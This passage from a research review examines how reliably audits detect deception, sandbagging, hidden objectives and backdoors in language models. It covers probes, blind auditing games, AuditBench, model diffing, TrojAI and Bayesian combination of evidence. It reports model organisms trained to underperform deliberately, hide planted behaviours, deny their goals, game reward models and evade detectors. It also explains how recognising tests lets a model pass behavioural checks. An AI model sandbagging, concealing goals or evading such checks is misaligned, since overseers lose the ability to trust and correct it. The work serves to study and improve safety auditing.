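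Two approaches partly avoid this problem. The first relies on what the model was told. If a prompt contains a plausible fact and the model denies it, the prompt is evidence of what the model believes, so researchers don't have to detect the lie first. As the Qwen example shows, this works less well for false or surprising facts. The second is to pursue a more limited aim that doesn't require proof of belief. An auditor who only wants help finding models with harmful goals can use a model organism that demonstrably pursues such a goal, whatever it believes. A developer does need proof of belief to claim, for instance, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a particular goal.

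### Easy and hard lies

Even with correct labels, a test can seem more accurate than it will be in practice if all the labelled cases are easy. Medical researchers, including Ransohoff and Feinstein and later Lijmer and colleagues, described this problem in tests tried on clear cases and healthy volunteers. Suppose a blood test flags 95% of patients with an advanced disease and 2% of healthy volunteers, a ratio of 47.5. Doctors need the test for people with early symptoms, whose diagnosis is uncertain. If it flags 50% of early cases and 20% of people whose similar symptoms have another cause, the ratio for these patients is only 2.5.

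Lies told on instruction resemble the advanced cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues used DolusChat, a dataset that gives a model some background facts, including a sensitive one, and pairs a truthful reply with a deceptive one. Probes trained and tested on this dataset had an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. The researchers also had the models write their own replies, often by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." An automated judge labelled these replies, and the researchers discarded refusals, ambiguous replies and any prompt that didn't yield both a clear lie and a clearly truthful answer, which removed about 10% of the prompts. This filtering gives cleaner labels, but it also removes borderline cases that a detector would have to handle in use. Some of the remaining lies are theatrical. One includes the stage direction "[Leaning in, speaking in a hushed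 tone]", which a probe could recognise without detecting any lie.

A detector can wrongly flag many truthful replies if it was trained on replies from a different source. The original DolusChat replies came from people or from other companies' models. At high-sensitivity settings, a detector trained on these flagged more than half of the truthful replies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the likelihood ratio for a flag was below 2 even if the detector caught every lie. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training the detector on the model's own replies largely fixed this at sensitivities up to 90%. Changing the type of lie had a similar effect for some models. Detectors trained on MASK and applied to DolusChat had false-positive rates above 30% for Qwen models at a sensitivity of 90%, which gives a ratio below 3.

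Examples of spontaneous deception, where a model deceives without being told to, are harder to collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues produced some by training models on the preferences of a simulated careless reviewer, who usually preferred a lie to the truth unless a detector flagged it. With the detector set to catch 99% of known lies, 34% of the smallest Llama model's replies were still deceptive and unflagged after training, compared with 14% for the largest. These percentages were measured at a separate, fixed threshold and are not the share of lies the detector missed. Because the training also rewarded lies that escaped the detector, these lies are a harsher test than most spontaneous lies would be.

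The effect of spontaneity is hard to isolate because spontaneous and instructed lies usually differ in other ways. The probe based on Apollo's method fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the belief-verified organisms of Cooney and colleagues. The subject of the lie must explain much of this fall, because the same probe scored only 0.5 when an untrained model received the gender secret in its prompt instead of learning it in training. Most of the prompted lies were about general knowledge, while the organisms lied about themselves. Separating the two effects would require instructed and spontaneous lies about the same subject, from the same model and in a similar style.

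### Easy and hard negatives

Models without the property can also be too easy to classify. An off-the-shelf assistant answering everyday requests gives little cause for suspicion, whereas the benign models in the sandbagging game behave oddly for other reasons. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary assistants and 30% of odd but harmless models, 30% is the relevant false positive rate for a tester investigating a model because it behaved oddly.

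Some tests can wrongly flag even ordinary models as having a hidden property. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, which many researchers use to build organisms, about four hidden behaviours it was never trained to have. It falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behaviour, while two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most one. If a model without the behaviour confesses on 20% of such questions, a single confession can multiply the odds that a model has the behaviour by at most 5. If the rate is 2.5%, or one question in 40, the limit is 40. An organism built on the same Llama model was also unreliable about its real goal. It said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", and it falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

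When researchers train a benign model, they know what they added, but they can't certify that the model they started from had no hidden goal. Nor can they certify this for any production model they use as a negative. If 1% of the supposedly benign models do have the goal, a test that catches 90% of models with the goal will have a measured false-positive rate of at least 0.9%, so the researchers can't demonstrate a likelihood ratio above 100. This error is conservative, since it makes a flag look like weaker evidence than it is.

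A hidden goal that all the models share would be a more serious problem. If a flaw in one developer's training process gave every model the same hidden goal, a tester who compared a new model with its predecessors would find no difference and might call the new one normal. Adding models from other developers would help, though they differ in many other ways too. Model organisms reduce this problem when researchers build the benign version from the same starting model as the version with the hidden goal. Both versions then have any goal that the starting model already had, so comparing them still measures how well a test detects the goal the researchers added. Researchers can't use this comparison to determine whether the starting model was safe.

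## Blind trials in which auditors judge whole models

In a blind trial, one team prepares models and a second team, the auditors, investigates them without knowing how they were trained. This tests everything that goes into a verdict on a whole model, including which methods the auditors choose and how they handle conflicting results. However, the auditors' tasks have differed between the main trials.

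Detection means deciding whether a model has a hidden property. Identification means naming the property when the auditor already knows there is one. Removal means changing a model so that it no longer has the property. An auditor who reports a hidden goal in every model would be useless for detection, even though they could be excellent at identification. A developer can also remove a property without finding out whether the model had it.

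### The sandbagging game

The UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a detection trial in December 2025 (Taylor and colleagues). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

The researchers named the models after trees. Cedar was the large Llama model that imitated a smaller one, and it underperformed on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Baobab and Maple were benign models with odd behaviours. Yew, also benign, was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look much larger.

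The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. It could compare each suspect with the small Llama model, which it knew to be benign, but not with the other suspects. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model. A referee also had to find its evidence clear enough.

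| Model | True status | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly without training (Oak) and two with it (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Counting a probability above 50% as a flag, the team flagged one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. The likelihood ratio for a flag was therefore 0.5 in the first phase and 0.75 in the second, which would make a flag slight evidence that a model was benign. But tossing a coin for each model would give at most one correct answer 19% of the time, so these results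 don't show that the team did worse than guessing.

The probabilities themselves contain a little more information. Among the six pairs of one sandbagger and one benign model, the AUROC rose from 0.33 to 0.58. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because it needed extreme ones to win under the rules.

The correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was also partly luck. The team gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, which it was, but gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, which it wasn't.

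Most of the wrong verdicts came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar imitated the same small model that Yew copied, so no reader could have told their answers apart where the imitation succeeded. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because a score so close to half might be deliberate. The team also looked for prompts that raised a model's scores, but some benign models gained more from these than Cedar did. In an easier practice game, where the benign models had no odd habits, the team had raised no false alarms and caught one of two sandbaggers.

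#### Why the probes both helped and misled

The team's deception probes scored Cedar higher than the small Llama model on many tests, and no other suspect had such consistently high scores. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The scores fell even after the researchers accounted for whether Cedar's answers were correct, so the probes were picking up more than mistakes, and the difference they found was not visible in the transcripts.

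They also responded to Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating multiple-choice options. The team could see this happening but had no way to subtract the effect. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.

The probes failed on Oak, but a positive control revealed the failure. The team told each model to underperform and checked whether its probe scores rose. Oak's didn't, so the team ignored its probe instead of treating low scores as a sign that Oak was not deliberately underperforming.

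According to Taylor and colleagues, the team would have reached somewhat better verdicts if it had relied more on the probes. But it had good reason to be cautious, since it had no record of how often such probes were right about whole models.

#### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a test question, trained a suspect on it repeatedly, and measured how much the suspect improved on the rest of the test. The training raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers tried it later, and Oak improved by 35 percentage points.

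One example was probably enough because a sandbagger already has the ability and only has to learn to use it. A benign model may also perform below its ability, for instance because it is unsure what kind of answer the test requires, and a demonstration can correct that too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team still suspected it. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, which would tend to exaggerate any model's improvement.

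The size of a gain could also mislead auditors. Oak's 35-point gain was far larger than the 13 points it gained from its password, so most of the improvement may have been unrelated to sandbagging.

A model that doesn't improve much is therefore probably not sandbagging in this way, while a model that does may or may not be. Developers don't need to resolve this ambiguity to remove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations before testing them for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

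The method needs a demonstration of the right task. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking at all, although training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking by 17 points. For open-ended work such as research, people may be unable to write a correct demonstration. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also resist training in ways that these two did not.

Taylor and colleagues tried further methods once they knew which models were sandbagging. One was to add random noise to a model's weights, to try to disrupt the sandbagging more than the ability. The best score with noise was on average 9.4% higher than the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 3.8% higher where it wasn't. Because scores usually rose in both cases, a blinded team would have found this method hard to use.

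### How many models a trial needs

Even if the blue team had classified all five models correctly, the trial would have been too small to estimate its error rates precisely. A procedure that wrongly flags 63% of benign models has about a 5% chance of flagging none of three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on the three benign models would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false-positive rate as high as 63%. Catching both sandbaggers would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 22%, because 0.22² ≈ 0.05.

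Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once. Flagging models at random would classify all five models correctly at most 3.5% of the time, and that is at the best flagging rate, 40%. A perfect score would have been some evidence that the team could do better than chance, but it would not have shown how much better.

The next table shows how the limit falls as the number of benign models grows, if none of them is flagged. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, it also shows the smallest likelihood ratio for a flag that is consistent with that limit, and how such a flag would change an initial suspicion of 10%.

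| Benign models, no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Likelihood ratio for a flag, at least | Suspicion after a flag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% | 6.5 | 42% |
| 59 | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 299 | 1% | 90 | 91% |

One false alarm raises the number of models without the property needed for the 5% limit from 59 to 93. Showing that the sensitivity is at least 90% also takes 29 models with the property, all of which must be caught. The blue team spent 32 person-hours per model in the first phase. At that rate, the 88 models needed if there are no false alarms would take one person about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks.

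The models would also have to be independent. Fifty-nine benign models built from the same original by the same recipe may all trigger a probe or all fail to trigger it, so testing them all could provide little more evidence than testing one. The results would also describe only one team of auditors, who can't repeat the trial once they know the answers. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, so they don't estimate error rates.

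### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

In March 2025, Anthropic ran a game that tested whether auditors could identify what was wrong with a model. Four teams investigated a model that sought high scores from reward models. They knew that something was wrong with it, and the game included no benign model.

Anthropic had taught the model about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models instead of 47 separate habits. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain it and list any others with the same cause.

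The three teams with access to the model's training data succeeded, and the one team without it failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the biases, and could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it. If access to the data made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without access. The statistical evidence that access helped is therefore weak, but the way the three teams found the answer makes the case much more convincing.

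The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to text about reward-model biases. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active.

Anthropic then found that the method, which had seemed to extract a secret from the model, did no better than searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the same sentence. The sentence and the data both discussed unwanted AI behaviour, so the search worked without the model's activations.

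The autoencoder did better in a second comparison. When the model adds chocolate to an omelette, a search for text similar to the recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. This is evidence that the method can explain a behaviour the auditor has already noticed. Including a benign model in the game would have helped to show how often the method gives an equally suspicious explanation for a harmless quirk.

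Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, partly because real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, because a new copy doesn't remember the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used such repeated audits to compare auditing tools on the 56 models of *AuditBench*. They trained four models to have each of 14 behaviours, two with example conversations and two with documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, one model received a weaker form of training not to confess and the other a stronger form.

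According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger form of this last step cut the share of test prompts on which models confessed from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on conversations.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its instructions were to find the planted behaviour, and at the end of each audit it made ten guesses. If another model judged that any of them described the behaviour, the audit was a success. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the success rates:

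| Tools | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditor with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

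The three best tools need no access to activations and work by getting the model to write something other than a normal reply. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, but when a tool made these models write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

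Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with easy targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

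Small differences between tools may not mean much. Each success rate comes from 896 audits, but auditors find some behaviours almost every time and others almost never, so repeated audits of one model add little information. If the correlation between audits of the same model were 0.5, the 896 would be equivalent to about 105 independent audits, and the 95% margin of error around 35.5% would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Comparing tools on the same models removes some of this uncertainty, and the gap between 35.5% and 58.0% is probably too large to be due to chance.

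#### From a tool's output to a verdict

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes. The agent never asked the model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the audits where it could. The best tools avoided this problem by having another model generate dozens of prompts at once. Summaries from Petri clearly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions in a model that faked solutions to coding tests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles.

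The blue team in the sandbagging game had the same difficulty: its probes were right about Cedar, but the team didn't act on them. An estimate of an audit's sensitivity therefore has to account for the auditor as well as the tools. If a tool reveals useful evidence about 80% of models with a property, and the auditor interprets that evidence correctly half the time, the audit catches 40% of those models through that tool.

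#### False alarms

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-positive rate. The success rates measure only how often the agent identifies the planted behaviour, and nobody can calculate from them how much an accusation by the agent should raise suspicion of a new model.

The agent's instructions require it to make ten guesses, so it would presumably make ten about a clean model too. Models steered towards honesty also often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

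Some of the missing information could come from audits that the researchers have already run. Each behaviour, such as concern for animal welfare, was trained into four of the 56 models, leaving 52 without that training. With chat alone, the agent named animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits of the four models trained to have it. If it also named animal welfare in 20% of audits of the other 52, the likelihood ratio would be 0.94/0.20, or about 4.7. At 1%, the ratio would be 94. These audits would still not show what the agent reports about a model with no planted behaviour. That would require separate audits of clean models, with the agent allowed to answer "nothing found".

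Some planted behaviours may also be weaker than others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Seven passed. An auditor who named the behaviours of only those seven would score 54%, and weak test models would account for part of the shortfall.

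The researchers had set these criteria in advance, and their own method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven. Even so, its true success rate could be as low as 65% for models whose behaviour is easy to trigger.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing looks for what changed when a developer fine-tuned a model. The method of Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text and subtracts their logits:

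difference = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original

At each position, the method records the tokens whose logits rose the most, then lists those that appear most often. For a model fine-tuned on documents about baking, "cake" may rank high even when none of the analysed text is about food.

A large difference may not be visible in what a model writes. Suppose the logit for "cake" rises from −2 to 1 in a sentence where the most likely word has a logit of 10. "Cake" is now about 20 times as probable as before (e³), but still about 8,000 times less probable than the most likely word (e⁹), so someone reading the model's output would almost never see it.

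On models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases with no hint of what to look for. It also did better than an earlier method based on activations. The earlier method worked less well when the fine-tuning data included unrelated text. Performance on such mixed data matters because Minder and colleagues, who developed the earlier method, argue that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to read. Kocher and colleagues added up to two parts of unrelated text for each part on the subject, and their method did better at every ratio tested.

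*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tried two further methods on *AuditBench*. The first takes the difference in weights between the suspect model and the original, and keeps only the strongest direction of change. It improved considerably on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. The second amplifies the differences between the two models' logits during text generation, so that suppressed words appear. It performed about as well, and also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original.

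These results are about identifying a hidden property, and diffing is less suited to detecting whether a model has one. Every fine-tuned model differs from its original, including the harmless ones, so a difference isn't evidence of a hidden property until somebody has judged what it means. Some differences only reflect how the researchers made the model. When Kocher and colleagues sorted the changed tokens into groups, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents. If the original model already had a hidden goal, subtracting it from the fine-tuned model would remove the evidence.

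The blue team in the sandbagging game couldn't use diffing, because it wasn't allowed to work out which original models the suspects came from. A similar trial that permitted diffing would show whether auditors can tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

### Contests with many clean and altered models

Research on backdoors, also called trojans, comes closest to measuring detection across whole models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme in 2020. Its evaluators trained many models, some with a backdoor and some without, and kept secret which were which while competing teams submitted automated detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

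Some detectors examine a model's weights without running it. They calculate statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with a backdoor. In seven rounds of the contest, the AUROC of one such detector ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. AUROC doesn't determine how many backdoors a detector would catch at a strict threshold, so the table gives rough estimates, which assume that the scores of clean and altered models follow bell curves of equal width.

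| Round | AUROC | Share of backdoors caught at a 5% false-positive rate, if the assumption holds | Likelihood ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 95% | 19 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 75% | 15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 24% | 4.9 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 21% | 4.1 |

The detector sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer. The contest also measured cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% would give a penalty of 0.69. In the third malware round the detector's penalty was 0.97, so its stated probabilities were worse than answering 50% every time, although it ranked the models better than chance. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure to avoid penalising detectors for poor calibration.

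These detectors also had a supply of labelled models made in the same way as the ones under test, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal would lack. Even so, detection became harder as models grew, because a larger model can spread the changes over more weights. Another family of detectors works backwards from the model to identify the backdoor's trigger as well as detect the backdoor. This takes far more computation but worked better on larger models. Reese and colleagues consider the number of possible triggers in today's large language models too great for the traditional methods.

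Some of the clean models had picked up false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted backdoor. Under the contest's labels, flagging such a model is a false alarm, even though the detector has found a real weakness. The false-positive rate therefore depends on whether the tester is looking for sabotage or for anything that could go wrong.

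TrojAI scored removal separately, with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of ordinary ability kept

If a treatment cuts the success rate of the trigger from 80% to 20%, it removes 75% of the backdoor's success. If the model's score on a general test also falls from 60% to 54%, the model keeps 90% of its ability. The fidelity is then 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68. The best entry on the leaderboard for language models reached 0.52, only slightly above the 0.45 for an entry labelled as an example. Even if the best entry's treatment had not reduced the models' ability, 48% of the backdoors' original success would have remained.

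## Combining several pieces of evidence

The auditors in the blind trials had several kinds of result for each model and had to reach one verdict from them. If one test gives the result E1 and another gives E2, Bayes' theorem combines them like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for E1 × ratio for E2 given E1

To find the ratio for E2 given E1, the tester considers only models that gave E1. If E1 does not change the probability of E2, both among models with the property and among those without it, the ratio for E2 given E1 equals the ratio for E2 alone, and the tester can multiply the separate ratios for E1 and E2. Statisticians call such results conditionally independent.

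Two good tests will usually agree across all models because both respond to the property, and a tester can still multiply their likelihood ratios despite this agreement. Multiplying becomes a problem when the tests tend to miss the same models that have the property, or to raise false alarms on the same models that lack it.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

Suppose three different behavioural tests always give clean results for benign models. A model with a hidden goal has a 20% chance of recognising all three and behaving well throughout. Otherwise, each test independently misses it 10% of the time. The probability that such a model passes any one test is:

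0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

Benign models always pass, so 0.28 is also the likelihood ratio for one clean test. A tester who multiplies the three ratios gets 0.28³, or 0.022, which suggests a 46-fold fall in the odds that the model has the goal. But the probability that a model with the goal passes all three tests is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10³ = 0.2008

The true fall is therefore only about 5-fold. A tester who started with a 10% suspicion would lower it to 0.2%, when the right figure is 2.2%.

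Most models that have the goal and pass one of these tests pass because they recognised it as a test, and those models will pass the others too. The first clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.28, but the second has a ratio of 0.74 once the tester knows the first, and the third has a ratio of 0.97. Kaur makes the general point that if a model adopts a single policy for behaving under test, and every result depends on that policy, then no combination of results can carry more information about the model than the policy does. Here, no number of tests of this kind could lower the odds that a model has the goal by more than a factor of five in total.

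Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two probes can overstate the evidence if their false positives share a cause. Suppose each probe flags 80% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of benign models, a likelihood ratio of 16. If both probes respond to the same odd writing habit, they may flag exactly the same 5% of benign models. In that case, if they flag models with the goal independently, the ratio for two flags is 0.64/0.05, or 12.8, rather than the 256 that multiplying gives. Two flags are then slightly weaker evidence than a flag from one probe considered alone, because a benign model with the habit always triggers both probes, while a model with the goal sometimes triggers only one.

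### Adding a probe to behavioural tests

A mediocre probe can add more evidence than another good behavioural test. Suppose the tester in the first example adds a probe that never flags benign models but misses 40% of models with the goal, whether or not they recognise the tests. If the probe doesn't flag the model, the odds that it has the goal are multiplied by 0.4, which brings the total fall in the odds to about 12-fold. Passing a fourth behavioural test like the other three would lower the odds by less than half a percent.

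Combining a probe with behavioural tests works only if they miss models for different reasons. If a goal is inactive in the situations the tester chose, as the Bird Labs goal was with free-tier customers, the model will behave well and the probe will also find nothing. Running the probe on different prompts from the behavioural tests reduces this risk. A probe applied to the model's written reasoning may mostly repeat what a person could learn from the text. If the same language model labels the probe's training data and grades the behavioural tests, its mistakes can affect both.

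The auditor can also make the pieces of evidence dependent on each other. Someone who knows that a probe fired may read an ambiguous transcript as sinister, so a second person should grade the transcripts without seeing the probe's scores.

Testers can use model organisms to measure how dependent two methods' errors are. Suppose a probe misses 8 of 20 organisms and a behavioural test misses 6. If the misses were independent, about 2.4 organisms would be missed by both (20 × 0.4 × 0.3). If the probe instead misses all 6 that the behavioural test missed, a negative probe result adds no evidence to a negative behavioural result. Twenty organisms give only a rough estimate, but it is better than assuming independence. Testers should also count how often both methods raise false alarms on the same benign models.

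### Searching until something turns up

An auditor may run many tests and report only the most striking result. Suppose one of 50 independent tests flags the suspect model. Each test flags 1% of benign models, and this one flags 60% of models with a hidden goal. Its flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60 and, taken alone, would raise a 10% suspicion to 87%. But a benign model has a 39% chance of triggering at least one of the 50 tests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If 95% of models with the goal would also trigger at least one, the likelihood ratio for "at least one flag" is only about 2.4, which raises the suspicion to 21%.

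A ratio of 60 would be correct if the auditor had chosen that test beforehand. When the auditor chooses a test because it fired, a reader needs the false-alarm rate of the whole search. Reporting all 50 results would help, since a benign model would trigger three or more of these tests only about 1.4% of the time.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% per test would keep the rate for the whole search at or below 1%, even if the tests weren't independent. But confirming a rate that low would take about 15,000 benign cases with no false alarms, which is infeasible when each case is a whole model.

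Another remedy is to register the plan in advance. Kaur recommends that developers state which harms they will test for, what failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and what results would change their decision. But strict registration would stop auditors from following up surprising results, which often lead to discoveries. A good compromise is for auditors to explore freely, then write down what they suspect and test it once on new prompts. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep some test sets private, so that developers can't train on them.

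Testing a flagged model on new prompts can show that the flag was a one-off accident, but it won't expose a false alarm caused by a lasting feature of the model, such as a harmless habit that looks like concealment on the test. To find out how often that happens, auditors have to put benign models through the same search, with the same tools, hours and freedom to choose. If they report something equally striking about 6 of 20 benign models, the search has a false-positive rate of about 30%, regardless of how many tests it included or how those tests depend on one another. Using AI agents as auditors makes this much more affordable.

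Comparison with a benign model matters even more when a program searches for the worst behaviour it can find. If each of 1,000 independently chosen prompts has a 0.5% chance of drawing an alarming reply from a benign model, the search will find at least one such reply 99.3% of the time. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, similarly argues that with enough optimisation pressure, it may be possible to make any model look misaligned.

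### How much evidence is enough

Even a correct likelihood ratio doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model. That also depends on the prior odds and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Kaur defines the cost ratio as the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected cost when the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are below one divided by the cost ratio. The evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio no higher than:

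threshold = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

Suppose three people agree that deploying a model with a hidden goal would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. They also agree that the three clean tests from the first example have a true ratio of 0.20, but before the tests they differed in how strongly they suspected a hidden goal.

| Suspicion before the tests | Highest ratio that permits deployment | Decision with the true ratio, 0.20 | Decision with the mistaken ratio, 0.022 |
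|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 10% | 0.09 | Wait | Deploy |
| 50% | 0.01 | Wait | Wait |

They can accept every number in the evaluation and still disagree about the release. Wrongly multiplying the ratios would change the decision for the person who started at 10%. Stronger evidence could bring all three to the same conclusion, but it would have to come from a different kind of test, because more tests like these can't push the ratio below 0.20.

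People may also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. If the person who started at 1% thought an unsafe deployment would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, their threshold for waiting would fall from 0.99 to 0.099, and they would wait too. If an evaluator publishes the likelihood ratio separately from the recommendation, readers can see which of these things they disagree about.

A strict threshold can require very long tests. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and uses a cost ratio of 100, so the threshold is 0.01. The test results must then favour a safe failure rate over one twice as high by 100 to 1. That would take 915 prompts with no failures if the higher rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

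The formula assumes only two choices. In practice a developer can also limit who uses a model, monitor it more closely or keep testing. These options make it reasonable to act on evidence that would be too weak to justify cancelling a release.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one tool among many in an audit. It can be useful even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because the auditors will investigate further. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. A developer could then base part of a safety argument on the detector.

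Finding leads and ruling out a hidden goal depend on different error rates. An auditor looking for leads mainly needs flags that are usually worth following up, while an auditor claiming that a model lacks a goal needs a detector that rarely misses one. On the model organisms whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues had verified, their own probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65. If its false-positive rate there was 1%, its sensitivity was about 31%. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 31, making it an excellent lead, but the absence of a flag would have a ratio of 0.70, which would lower a 50% suspicion only to 41%.

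A tester needs a ratio of about 0.053 to get from a 50% suspicion to the 95% claim. Ten independent denials without a flag would be enough, since their combined ratio is 0.70¹⁰, or about 0.03. But ten denials of the same goal by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the probe can't detect how this model represents its goal, it will probably miss all ten lies.

The 95% figure also mixes evidence with prior belief. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has the property needs a likelihood ratio of only 0.47 to be 95% confident that it doesn't, and someone who starts at 4% can claim that confidence without running any test. A developer who relies on the strong hope should say how much of the 95% comes from the detector.

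Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well beyond the reach of current methods, while the weak hope remains plausible. This is a fair reading of their results. They still prefer to aim for the strong hope, because the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals across many situations to pursue a coherent plan without getting caught.

### Persuading other people

A flag may be strong evidence and still fail to persuade anyone to act. Redwood Research argues that evidence of misalignment has to rest at least partly on behaviour to prompt a costly response, such as withdrawing a model. In one hypothetical case, a tool reads a model's internals and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. The author doubts that they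 would respond strongly, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. The same doubt applies to a deception probe that fires more often when testers give the model a fake chance to escape.

The essay still describes several uses for internal evidence. A probe might lead testers to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, or help explain a bad action they have already seen. Staff who trust the probe could take precautions that require little effort without convincing anyone else, or a company could commit in advance to a particular response if the probe fires. Researchers could also use a detector to judge attempts at removing misalignment. If they train a model against the detector, however, a later negative result is weaker evidence that the misalignment is gone, because the model may have learned to avoid detection while keeping the goal.

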